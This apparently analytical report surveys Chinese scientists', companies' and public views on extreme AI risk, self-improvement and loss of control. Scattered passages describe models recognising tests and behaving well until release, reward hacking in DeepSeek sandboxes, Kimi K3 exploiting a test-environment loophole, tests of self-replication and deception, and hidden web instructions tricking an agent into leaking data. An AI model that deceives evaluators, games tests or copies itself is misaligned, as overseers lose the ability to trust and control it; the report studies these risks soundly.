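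Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers also work on recursive self-improvement, the technology that most worries Amodei. On 17 September 2026, five days after his essay, they joined colleagues from Tsinghua University and ByteDance in publishing a road map for it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the last of the five stages, an AI would keep refining the methods used to improve AI. The researchers asked for strict safeguards, including verified test environments for every update, but also presented automated research as a competitive advantage. American laboratories also normally work on both safety testing and self-improvement.

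### Zhang Bo

Zhang bases his argument on machines that already exist. He divides AI into three generations. The first followed rules written by people and was too rigid. The second learns from data, which makes it more capable but also fragile and hard to explain or control. When he said in 2022 that people had already lost control of crude machines, he meant this second generation. He hopes a third will combine knowledge with data and fix these faults.

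But Zhang doesn't expect complete control even then, because he thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, better engineering can reduce the problem but not remove it, and a developer who insists on total obedience would have to accept a less intelligent system.

He recommended legal constraints and public scrutiny to address deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wanted rigorous testing, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but considered deepfake fraud a present danger. He has since said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should be restricted.

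### Yi Zeng

Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the most outspoken of the group. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind will be present". He argued that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. That year he also signed the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

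Zeng explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He expects a superintelligence to be more like a living being than a tool, with thoughts that people often cannot follow. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Developers now teach models values mainly by having people rate their answers and training the models towards the ones people prefer, but Zeng thinks this will probably fail with a superintelligence. He said the machine would ideally develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, and that it is better to "slow down a bit" until the foundations are safe.

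The weakest part of Zeng's argument is his hope that machines will develop their own morality. They might arrive at bad values, and he doesn't explain how anyone would notice in time. His case for slowing down doesn't depend on that hope, only on the claim that no reliable method exists today. He repeated that claim in April 2026 on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

The interview also suggests that a Chinese scientist could safely call for slower progress while asking for international cooperation. The interviewer was a People's Daily commentator, and China Daily printed the text with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Such calls were evidently much less acceptable from the heads of rival American companies. Seven months later, China Daily dismissed their appeals for moderation as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China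 is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Andrew Yao

Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua, warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so the memo is weak evidence of how often Chinese scientists talk this way.

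Deception matters because developers learn whether a model is safe mainly by testing it. A model that recognised a test could behave well until its release. More tests of the same kind would then only add false reassurance. Chinese regulators had a similar concern by 2024, when TC260 told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

### Joint statements and CnAISDA

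Yao has also signed safety proposals from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In 2024, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of BAAI, among the main signatories, alongside Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. A year earlier, participants had asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to define red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

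Other Chinese scientists, who did not regularly attend such meetings, supported the 2023 pause letter. The South China Morning Post article *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted experts in mainland China and Hong Kong who thought progress was "too fast". It also reported that some practitioners said the letter was sowing fear.

Some of the same people created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua. When Wasil and Durgin wrote in 2024, several countries were linking their AI safety institutes into an international network, and China had neither joined nor announced an institute. A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment study dates CnAISDA's launch to February 2025, while MIRI dates its founding to June.

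CnAISDA's Chinese name translates more literally as a "research network" for AI development and safety, in that order, which describes its authority better than the English name does. The CAC and TC260 already regulate AI, so CnAISDA's influence depends on whether officials listen to its members and whether foreign institutes accept it as their counterpart. Its leaders are well placed to achieve both, but Chinese companies are not obliged to act on a warning from Yao.

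### Gao Wen and the case against slowing down

Gao Wen argued against a slowdown on 2 December 2026, at a Hong Kong forum organised by three universities. Two days earlier, Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays saying that their companies had slowed some internal work. Gao replied that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should not "hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) takes these quotations from the South China Morning Post's report of the next day. The state news agency Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), does not mention Gao, so his remark is better evidence of his own view than of a message that Beijing wanted to broadcast.

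He wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy, but he made an exception for systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception is consistent with his record. In 2021 he thought an unchecked intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, and in 2024 he considered AGI distant. Someone with both views has good reason to regulate a narrow class of future systems and leave the rest alone.

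Systems in that class are hard to recognise in time. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that covers only systems able to exceed their design could start to apply after one has already done so. Gao's exception could also be broad. The last stage of the Chinese road map for self-improvement describes a system that changes how AI improves, and a strict regulator might well put such a system in the restricted class.

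Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argues in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI development, not powerful figures with vested interests. He compares AI to civil aviation, where strict rules and innovation coexist, and calls for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison is less favourable to fast development than he suggests. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Under similar rules, AI companies in China and the US would release models more slowly than they do now.

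### Defining risk as a contest between states

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, offers a different kind of dissent. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI threatens human survival and then return to competing. Dong answers that no one can yet measure the danger the way people can measure a nuclear blast, so each party describes it in terms that suit its own strengths.

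Dong argues that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. On this account, Europe emphasises ethics, where it can build on its experience of regulating data, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong applies the same reasoning to China as to OpenAI, Anthropic and the academic professions.

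Dong's explanation is incomplete, because countries can agree on a danger and still compete if each fears the other will keep going. The nuclear arms race happened even though the effects of the bomb were easy to measure. A description can also be true even if it serves the interests of the party giving it. Dong accepts that safeguards are needed however people define the risks, and recommends testing different systems of governance in practice instead of adopting one global framework. That would work for risks where countries can learn from their mistakes, but it offers much less protection against an extinction risk, because one country's failed experiment would affect everyone.

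### Comparisons of documents and Fudan's work on superintelligence

Two studies have compared the countries more systematically, but both depend heavily on their choice of texts. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and preferred statements by officials, senior professors and other likely advisers. For the American side, they relied mainly on policymakers and on testimony to Congress. They found worries about intelligence explosions, self-replication and loss of control in both countries. But they deliberately collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out the debate over whether those risks are plausible, so their work shows that such statements exist in China but not how common they are. They attribute the existential concern to an influential minority of Chinese scholars.

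In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in the original languages, rather than relying on individual statements. They found considerable overlap on topics such as the transparency and reliability of systems, which have little to do with extinction. According to the summary of their findings in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), American laboratories were already defining and testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. The documents were collected in April 2024, before any of the three versions of the governance framework, so the study provides a baseline rather than a current picture.

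Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, holds a similar view. CNA quoted him as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them.

In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University in Shanghai argue that the risk depends on AGI or superintelligence, which still faces obstacles. They describe human extinction as the possible end point, including through changes in warfare and the climate. But they also treat biased algorithms and lost jobs as the present stage of existential risk. English-speaking specialists would not class those harms as existential risks, so a search for the Chinese term will pick up papers that are largely about ordinary social harm.

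Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews several ways to contain a superintelligence. One is to delay the technology deliberately by feeding models so much machine-made data that their quality collapses. Another is to use weaker systems to align stronger ones, which Yang considers well grounded except for the paradox that the weak would have to defeat the strong. Yang's own proposal is that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends in themselves. If ordered to shut down, it would comply without trying to talk people out of it or copying itself elsewhere. The proposal is clear about how the machine should behave, but the hard part is building one that holds to this principle when it could disobey.

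A Fudan team led by Yang published a longer study at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke there. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, summarises it. The team proposes ethical contracts between people and intelligent machines, with software monitoring for conflicts and a human committee making the final decision. This plan has the same problem, because a contract protects people only if the stronger party keeps to it.

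### A few names or a whole field?

Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan appear repeatedly in this record, at the UN, on panels, in foreign memos and at the head of CnAISDA. The Logogram author chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang because they were among the most vocal on safety, and selecting people that way will exaggerate how worried Chinese scientists are. A reader commenting on the article searched a map of research and found only eight clusters of AI safety papers in which China had a share above 10%. The topics listed were mostly attacks on models, explainability and safe training methods. This informal search suggests that most Chinese safety researchers work on problems much less severe than human extinction.

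The concern extends beyond the famous names. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist in Guangzhou, warned in 2020 that machines defending a "right to survive" might fight people. Yang's 2026 team had 12 writers and nine expert advisers from fields including law, philosophy and journalism. These examples are enough to reject the idea that a handful of English-speaking scientists invented the Chinese discussion for foreigners. They don't show what a typical researcher believes, and none of these people can speak for the engineers who train models at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

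### Imported and home-grown arguments

Some critics think Chinese warnings about existential risk are borrowed from abroad. The table compares the main arguments with their closest known predecessors, several of which Logogram identified.

| Argument | Who makes it in China | Closest predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion is catastrophic by default | Huang, Gao and co-authors | Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* |
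| Small errors in a machine's goals grow with its power | Zeng | Bostrom and Stuart Russell |
| Safety should rise in step with capability | Zhou | Probably a graph by the American testing group METR |
| A model should keep revising its idea of human values | Zhou and colleagues | Russell |
| More intelligence means less obedience | Zhang Bo | His own work on the generations of AI |
| A machine needs compassion of its own | Zeng | No clear single source |

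The ideas in the first four rows closely follow Western work, and Yang's principle of treating humans as ends comes from Immanuel Kant. Zeng's idea about compassion is harder to trace to a source. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI should have something like maternal instincts, but Zeng had made a related point in 2023, when he asked why a superintelligence should be kind to people if people cannot be kind to other forms of life. Ancient Chinese philosophers argued over whether goodness is innate, but Zeng did not cite any of them in the interview.

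People can sincerely believe an argument they borrowed, and most American engineers also learned these ideas from Bostrom or his readers. But agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a shared source. If Huang and Bengio both reason from the same account of an intelligence explosion, the second endorsement adds less than it would if each had reached the conclusion separately. Zhang's warning is more independent, because he drew it from the faults of neural networks already in use. However, he mostly inferred from those faults that today's systems are unreliable, which is a much smaller claim than that future ones could end humanity.

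## What Chinese AI companies say and do about extreme risk

People at China's large AI companies talk readily about artificial general intelligence. When they mention danger, they usually mean misbehaving agents, cyberattacks or lost jobs. Their actions resemble those of American companies more than their statements do. In August 2026, for example, Zhipu delayed a release because its model had become good at hacking. They disagree most clearly with Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to slow down.

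### Eric Xu's doubt

Eric Xu (徐直军), Huawei's rotating chairman, responded to the American warnings on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay. He told reporters in Shanghai that American companies have so much computing power that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese companies might therefore have to "speed up their pace" until they could feel such risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

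Xu did not dismiss the danger or say what it was. The Hong Kong Economic Journal gave his verb as *chajue* (察覺), to notice or detect, which suggests that the danger is real but Chinese companies lack the means to see it. So he may agree with Amodei that the risk exists but disagree about the remedy.

Xu's advice makes sense for some failures. A company whose agent deletes the wrong files can restore them, fix the agent and understand the risk better afterwards. But the advice is weakest for the kind of risk that worries Amodei most, because the first experience of losing control of a powerful system may come too late to be useful.

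Huawei has a commercial interest, because it is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced models. But that interest is easy to exaggerate. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough of this equipment to meet domestic demand, so he hardly needed faster development to sell what it had. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reported that an Oxford researcher also accepted Xu's premise.

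### DeepSeek's "untrustworthy" agents

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the company, warned the World Internet Conference of social upheaval, though not of human extinction. He said AI might begin to threaten jobs within five to ten years and could take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He wanted technology companies to act as "defenders" at that point.

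*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a September 2026 technical paper with more than 100 authors, Liang listed last, states that "agent execution is untrustworthy" (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Some foreign readers took the paper as a warning. A Bloomberg column, published in The Korea Times as *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cited it as evidence that Chinese companies know about the danger.

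In context, the sentence has a much narrower meaning. The paper describes the system that gives each of DeepSeek's agents a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it can practise tasks during training. The sentence is sixth in a list of seven facts about this work, after points about sudden bursts of demand and the variety of software. The engineers explain that an agent may disrupt other jobs by corrupting files, using up resources or interfering with other parts of the system. They were worried about keeping a data centre running, and the passage isn't evidence either way about whether Liang fears extinction.

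However, the engineers also built safeguards that someone worried about loss of control would want:

- DeepSeek keeps the servers that run its training on a separate network from the sandboxes, where models run code they have written themselves. All traffic between the two has to pass through one gateway.
- Engineers can decide which outside services each sandbox may reach. One example in the paper allows downloads from one public software library and blocks another.
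- The system tries to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- Authorised agents can create projects of their own and hand over part of their computing quota, but they cannot pass on more resources or permissions than they have.

Reward hacking is a small-scale version of the problem that Yi Zeng and the Qiushi author described, in which a machine pursues a goal its makers did not intend. The last safeguard also shows that DeepSeek is willing to give agents some control over resources, within fixed limits. Those limits have to be automatic because one unit of the system serves about three million sandboxes a day, too many for people to watch.

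A second DeepSeek report from the same month, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists the need to contain misbehaviour by "increasingly capable agents" among the main bottlenecks in training at this scale. The word "bottleneck" presents the misbehaviour as a problem that slows work down, but the report also links it to growing capability, and that link is a central premise of the American warnings. The DeepSeek engineer who rejected Amodei's proposal objected to the companies behind it and, as far as is known, has not contradicted this premise.

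### Self-improvement as a selling point

Chinese companies sound least like Amodei when they discuss recursive self-improvement. On 13 September 2026, the day after his essay, Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising, or close to US$3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system", CNA reported. Zhipu wants investors to fund this work, but the plan doesn't show how close the company is to building such a system.

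MiniMax researchers described a more modest step in the article "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution". They said that one of their models could update its memory and build complex skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments, and that the results then fed back into the model's own learning. This falls well short of redesigning the methods of AI research, which is the last stage of the road map that ByteDance researchers helped to write.

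Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a Beijing forum in January 2026 that models were already learning by themselves, and that the change was gradual rather than sudden. His account is less alarming than the leap described in version 2.0 of the official safety framework.

Alibaba has stated the largest ambition. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), said at the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a starting point. He said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence (超级人工智能) that improves itself and surpasses people in every respect. Gao Wen and his colleagues had warned in 2021 that much the same progression from AGI to superintelligence would end in catastrophe by default.

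Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that China is pursuing AGI this way "without looking like it". According to the Korea Times column, she thinks many people in the West don't realise how far along China is, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms.

A company that often uses the word "AGI" may be no more committed to building it than one that avoids the word, because "AGI" can be little more than a marketing term. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that openly jokes about the hype around the technology. ByteDance and Zhipu sent flowers when it opened.

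### AGI without superintelligence?

Companies may also use "AGI" to mean something less frightening than Amodei has in mind. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as a system smart enough to do human work, rather than as something godlike. Jacques Thibodeau, who wrote the LessWrong post about the Qiushi article, has a similar impression that the companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, that would explain a good deal, because someone who expects AI to become a competent worker will worry about unemployment, as Chen did, but has little reason to worry about extinction.

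Wu's speech is a clear exception. Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, either believes in superintelligence or thinks it useful to promise it to customers and shareholders. His engineers may disagree, and Thibodeau's impression could still be right about most of the people who do the work.

The table applies the five questions to each company. Where it says "Nothing found", the company may still have spoken about the subject. ChinAI, for instance, has pointed readers to an open discussion among the heads of AI teams at Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and much material of this kind never appears in English.

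| Company | Dangers named | How likely, how soon | Cause | Who should act | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Misbehaving agents, mass job losses | Agents misbehave now; job losses over 5 to 20 years | More capable AI | Technology companies | One engineer rejected it |
| Zhipu | Hacking with its own model | Now | The model's skill at exploiting security flaws | The company and vetted partners | Delayed one release by two weeks |
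| Moonshot | Cyberattacks | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| MiniMax | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found, but it promotes self-improvement |
| Alibaba | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found, but it aims for superintelligence |
| Tencent | Nothing found | Expects gradual self-learning | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
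| Huawei | Unspecified risks reported by American companies, agent security | Perhaps once Chinese models are stronger | Greater capability | Nothing found | Speed up, while balancing risk |

The likelihood column has no estimates for loss of control or extinction, though these matter most for comparing beliefs. Almost every filled cell in the table depends on one or two people or a single release. DeepSeek's row combines evidence from a researcher's speech, two engineering reports and an anonymous engineer, and the people behind these sources may never have discussed the subject with each other.

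### Promises on paper

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a voluntary set of safety commitments in December 2024. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. Scott Singer of Carnegie called this "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

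Companies can agree to these three promises fairly easily because none sets a point at which they must stop. A company could set up a team, find a serious danger, describe it openly and release the model anyway.

Zhipu had accepted a stricter obligation in May 2024, when it signed the same commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, but they are more specific, so outsiders can more easily check whether companies keep them.

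In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which applies this idea in China. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark intolerable risks. Under the framework, which no company has to follow, developers should suspend the development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. These written conditions for stopping are notable because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, usually talks about raising safety rather than slowing capability.

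### Who tests the models

The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. Models showed early signs of deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research, but none crossed a red line. The reasoning models were both more capable and less safe. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories, and concluded that China cares about the same risks.

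Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objected that Chinese regulators' safety tests largely measure whether a model agrees with the Party. That is a fair criticism of Clark's general claim about "China". But no regulator required the Shanghai researchers to test for self-replication, so their work is better evidence than the official tests of what Chinese safety researchers think is important.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later round, which examined loss of control in more depth. The researchers studied agents that go wrong as they expand their own memories and tools, and tested whether models could copy themselves when resources were limited. They also looked at emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. And they observed OpenClaw, a popular agent program, as it interacted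 with other agents on the social network Moltbook.

Chinese researchers now test most of the steps in the official takeover scenario, but they mostly work outside the companies. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT then invited companies to register for a new round. A company that expects a poor result can decline to register, so the scores may make the industry look better than it is.

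ByteDance shows why a new department is weak evidence of concern about extreme risk. The company has reportedly created a top-level unit for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed, its model team. But the work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. The unit may also do important safety work, but its name isn't enough to show that.

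### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is the best example of a Chinese company acting on a danger in its own model. On 14 August 2026, Zhipu warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. For that reason, the company said it would hold back the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. The delay would last two weeks while Zhipu tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

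During the delay, vetted security partners evaluated the model. Zhipu published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking.

The difference matters because Zhipu cannot take the weights back. If someone finds a new way to misuse GLM-5.3 in the third week, the company can warn people and release a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. OpenAI, by contrast, can close an account or change the model everyone uses. Two weeks may be enough for partners to fix some security flaws, but it is not enough to protect against a model that escapes control, because nobody could be sure of shutting down every copy.

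The delay also had commercial advantages. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking implies that it is very capable, which may attract customers who want to test their own defences. But the delay also put Zhipu at a disadvantage by giving competitors two weeks in a month when Chinese companies were releasing models rapidly.

The American company Frontier Security reported in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a test environment, according to The Korea Times. Moonshot later restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Like Zhipu's delay, this was a response to misuse by people, not to a model getting around its restrictions.

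### Monitoring results and outside grades

Concordia AI found the same imbalance more widely. In May 2026, its monitoring platform's report for the first quarter showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that customers and regulators notice when a chatbot helps a criminal, but few would notice if a model became slightly better at hiding its intentions, so a company gains little from fixing that.

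In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its platform the month before, so part of the increase may come from changes in how it measures risk. The direction of the change still fits DeepSeek's experience that agents become harder to contain as they improve.

The Future of Life Institute, the American group that organised the 2023 pause letter, graded Chinese and American AI companies on safety in its December 2025 index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did xAI and Meta. No company got above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced systems.

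These grades separate three leading American companies from everyone else, including xAI and Meta, which are also American. If nationality were the main influence on safety practices, those two should have scored more like Anthropic than like Zhipu. The graders depend heavily on what companies make public, so a Chinese company that tests its models but doesn't disclose it will get a poor grade. The institute also has strong views about which risks matter, and an engineer who doubts that superintelligence is possible would design a different index.

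### Does the capability lag explain it?

Xu's explanation is that Chinese companies have not yet built systems that would frighten them. There is good evidence that they are behind American companies. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by CNA, put the American lead at several months and said that limits on computing power "do still bite" in China.

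The GLM-5.3 delay supports Xu's view. Zhipu warned about its model's hacking skills when those skills had nearly reached the level of American models. If other Chinese companies give similar warnings as they catch up, experience will seem to explain much of the difference, at least for cyber risks.

A lag in capability explains Chinese companies' position on extinction less well, because American developers were worried about extinction before they had much experience of dangerous systems. Amodei and Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, when the leading American model was GPT-4. Chinese companies have since passed that level of capability, but their chief executives have not issued a similar joint statement. Huang Tiejun also didn't need a powerful model to write about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. The lag delays only incidents, and some people are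 persuaded by arguments instead.

A more defensible version is that experience matters mainly to people who weren't persuaded by the argument. If so, Chinese companies should become more worried after a serious incident of their own, even if their models are still behind. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into another company's servers and its developers treated that purely as a security bug, it would be evidence against this version too.

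### Open weights and distrust of American companies

DeepSeek and its competitors became popular by releasing models that customers can download, modify and run themselves. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that people liked DeepSeek's early models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, even if not the best at every task. A chief executive who said such a model might escape human control would be arguing against releasing it. Anthropic does not have this problem because it runs its models on computers it controls or rents, and it can present that control as a safety feature.

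Fear of discouraging investors is a weaker explanation. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic flagged existential concerns in the prospectus for its stock market listing, so a company can raise money while warning about its product. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot had just raised funds at a valuation of about US$50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to completing a US$12 billion round. Investors evidently weren't demanding warnings from either company, but nothing suggests that a warning would have deterred them.

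The best way to test whether open weights affect what companies say about extreme risk is to compare companies within each country. If the business model matters most, American companies that publish their weights should sound more like DeepSeek than like Anthropic, and Chinese companies that keep their best models closed should be more willing to warn about extreme risk than those that publish theirs. If all the Chinese companies sound alike regardless of business model, something else must explain what they say.

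The DeepSeek engineer gave distrust as the reason, and some Chinese researchers share the state media's suspicion that a slowdown would protect the American lead, according to Hall, Pan and Baptista in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*. Amodei gave them some reason to think so when he said, in a passage quoted by Qian, that a key part of the plan was to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

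The companies are also in a dispute with Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their models on the answers. An engineer at one of the accused companies could find Amodei's arguments about control convincing and still refuse to let him set the pace of AI development.

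Distrust therefore explains the last column of the table much better than the first. It is a reason to reject an American proposal but not to ignore the danger, since people could propose their own pause or one with equal limits on both countries. If Chinese developers rejected a slowdown proposed by a Chinese scientist, with inspections in both countries, distrust of Anthropic could not be the main reason.

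### State supervision

Public warnings may hurt companies that depend on the state's approval. Colville argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. DeepSeek is also partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. A founder who said publicly that such a model threatened humanity would contradict that judgement and damage the company.

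Chinese AI companies may also see no need for such warnings because the state supervises AI and warns the public itself. In March 2026 the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. American chief executives have less reason to assume that someone else will act, and some have used their warnings to ask for regulation.

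If Chinese developers stay quiet because warnings would hurt them, we would expect some to be more worried in private than in public, and to speak more openly after they leave the company or move abroad. If they stay quiet because warnings seem unnecessary, we would expect their public calm to be sincere, and we would expect them to say that regulators are handling the risk. Neither explanation can be complete, because Zhipu warned about its own model and Zeng called for slower progress in an interview with a Chinese newspaper.

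### A real difference of belief

The remaining possibility is that Chinese developers know the American arguments and find them less convincing. They have had the opportunity to learn them. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that every laboratory the visitors saw still looked to Silicon Valley, and that some technicians built their models with Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code. DeepSeek's founder started hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. If Chinese developers dismiss superintelligence, it is probably not because they are unaware of the American debate.

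The definition of AGI as a system that can do human work suggests a difference of belief, as does Thibodeau's impression, while Wu's speech suggests the opposite. But a company's definition may reflect what it can sell, and Thibodeau's impression may reflect who was there to meet. Engineers' estimates of the risk would be much better evidence, particularly if they were anonymous and came from people in similar jobs in both countries.

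Chinese engineers who work in American laboratories would make a useful comparison. If they share their American colleagues' fears, the workplace probably matters more than nationality or upbringing. If they sound more like engineers at DeepSeek, a difference in belief becomes more plausible. Researchers would still have to account for self-selection, since people who fear AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, and those who don't may prefer a company that is trying to go faster.

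## Surveys of researchers, students and the public

None of the main surveys reports separately on the staff of Chinese AI developers, so nobody can yet compare DeepSeek's engineers with Anthropic's. The closest groups surveyed are Chinese AI researchers, researchers around the world who took their first degree in Asia, and students at China's two leading universities. The Chinese respondents are generally hopeful about AI, but their answers on whether it could end humanity depend heavily on how the question is worded.

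### Chinese researchers on "strong AI"

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of people in China about "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that covered both human-level AI and superintelligence. Yi Zeng and Kang Sun put the questionnaire online from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and shared it among contacts on the messaging app WeChat. They received 1,032 valid answers. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI development.

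In the English version, the key question reads "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" Of the respondents, 68% said yes, and 77% said that people should develop strong AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have said yes to both. Gao Wen holds similar views on both questions.

The 68% is hard to compare with other figures. Respondents couldn't indicate how likely they thought disaster was, so a yes could mean a 1% chance or a 90% chance. They also had to suppose that strong AI exists and decide for themselves what "existential risk" meant, a term that in Chinese writing can include lost jobs. When they described the risks in their own words, they mentioned loss of control most often, but unemployment and inequality also came up frequently.

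People in AI fields were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk. Of 63 distinguished scholars recruited with help from BAAI and three professional societies, 72% saw one. The four-point gap between them and the whole sample could easily be chance, because the group is so small.

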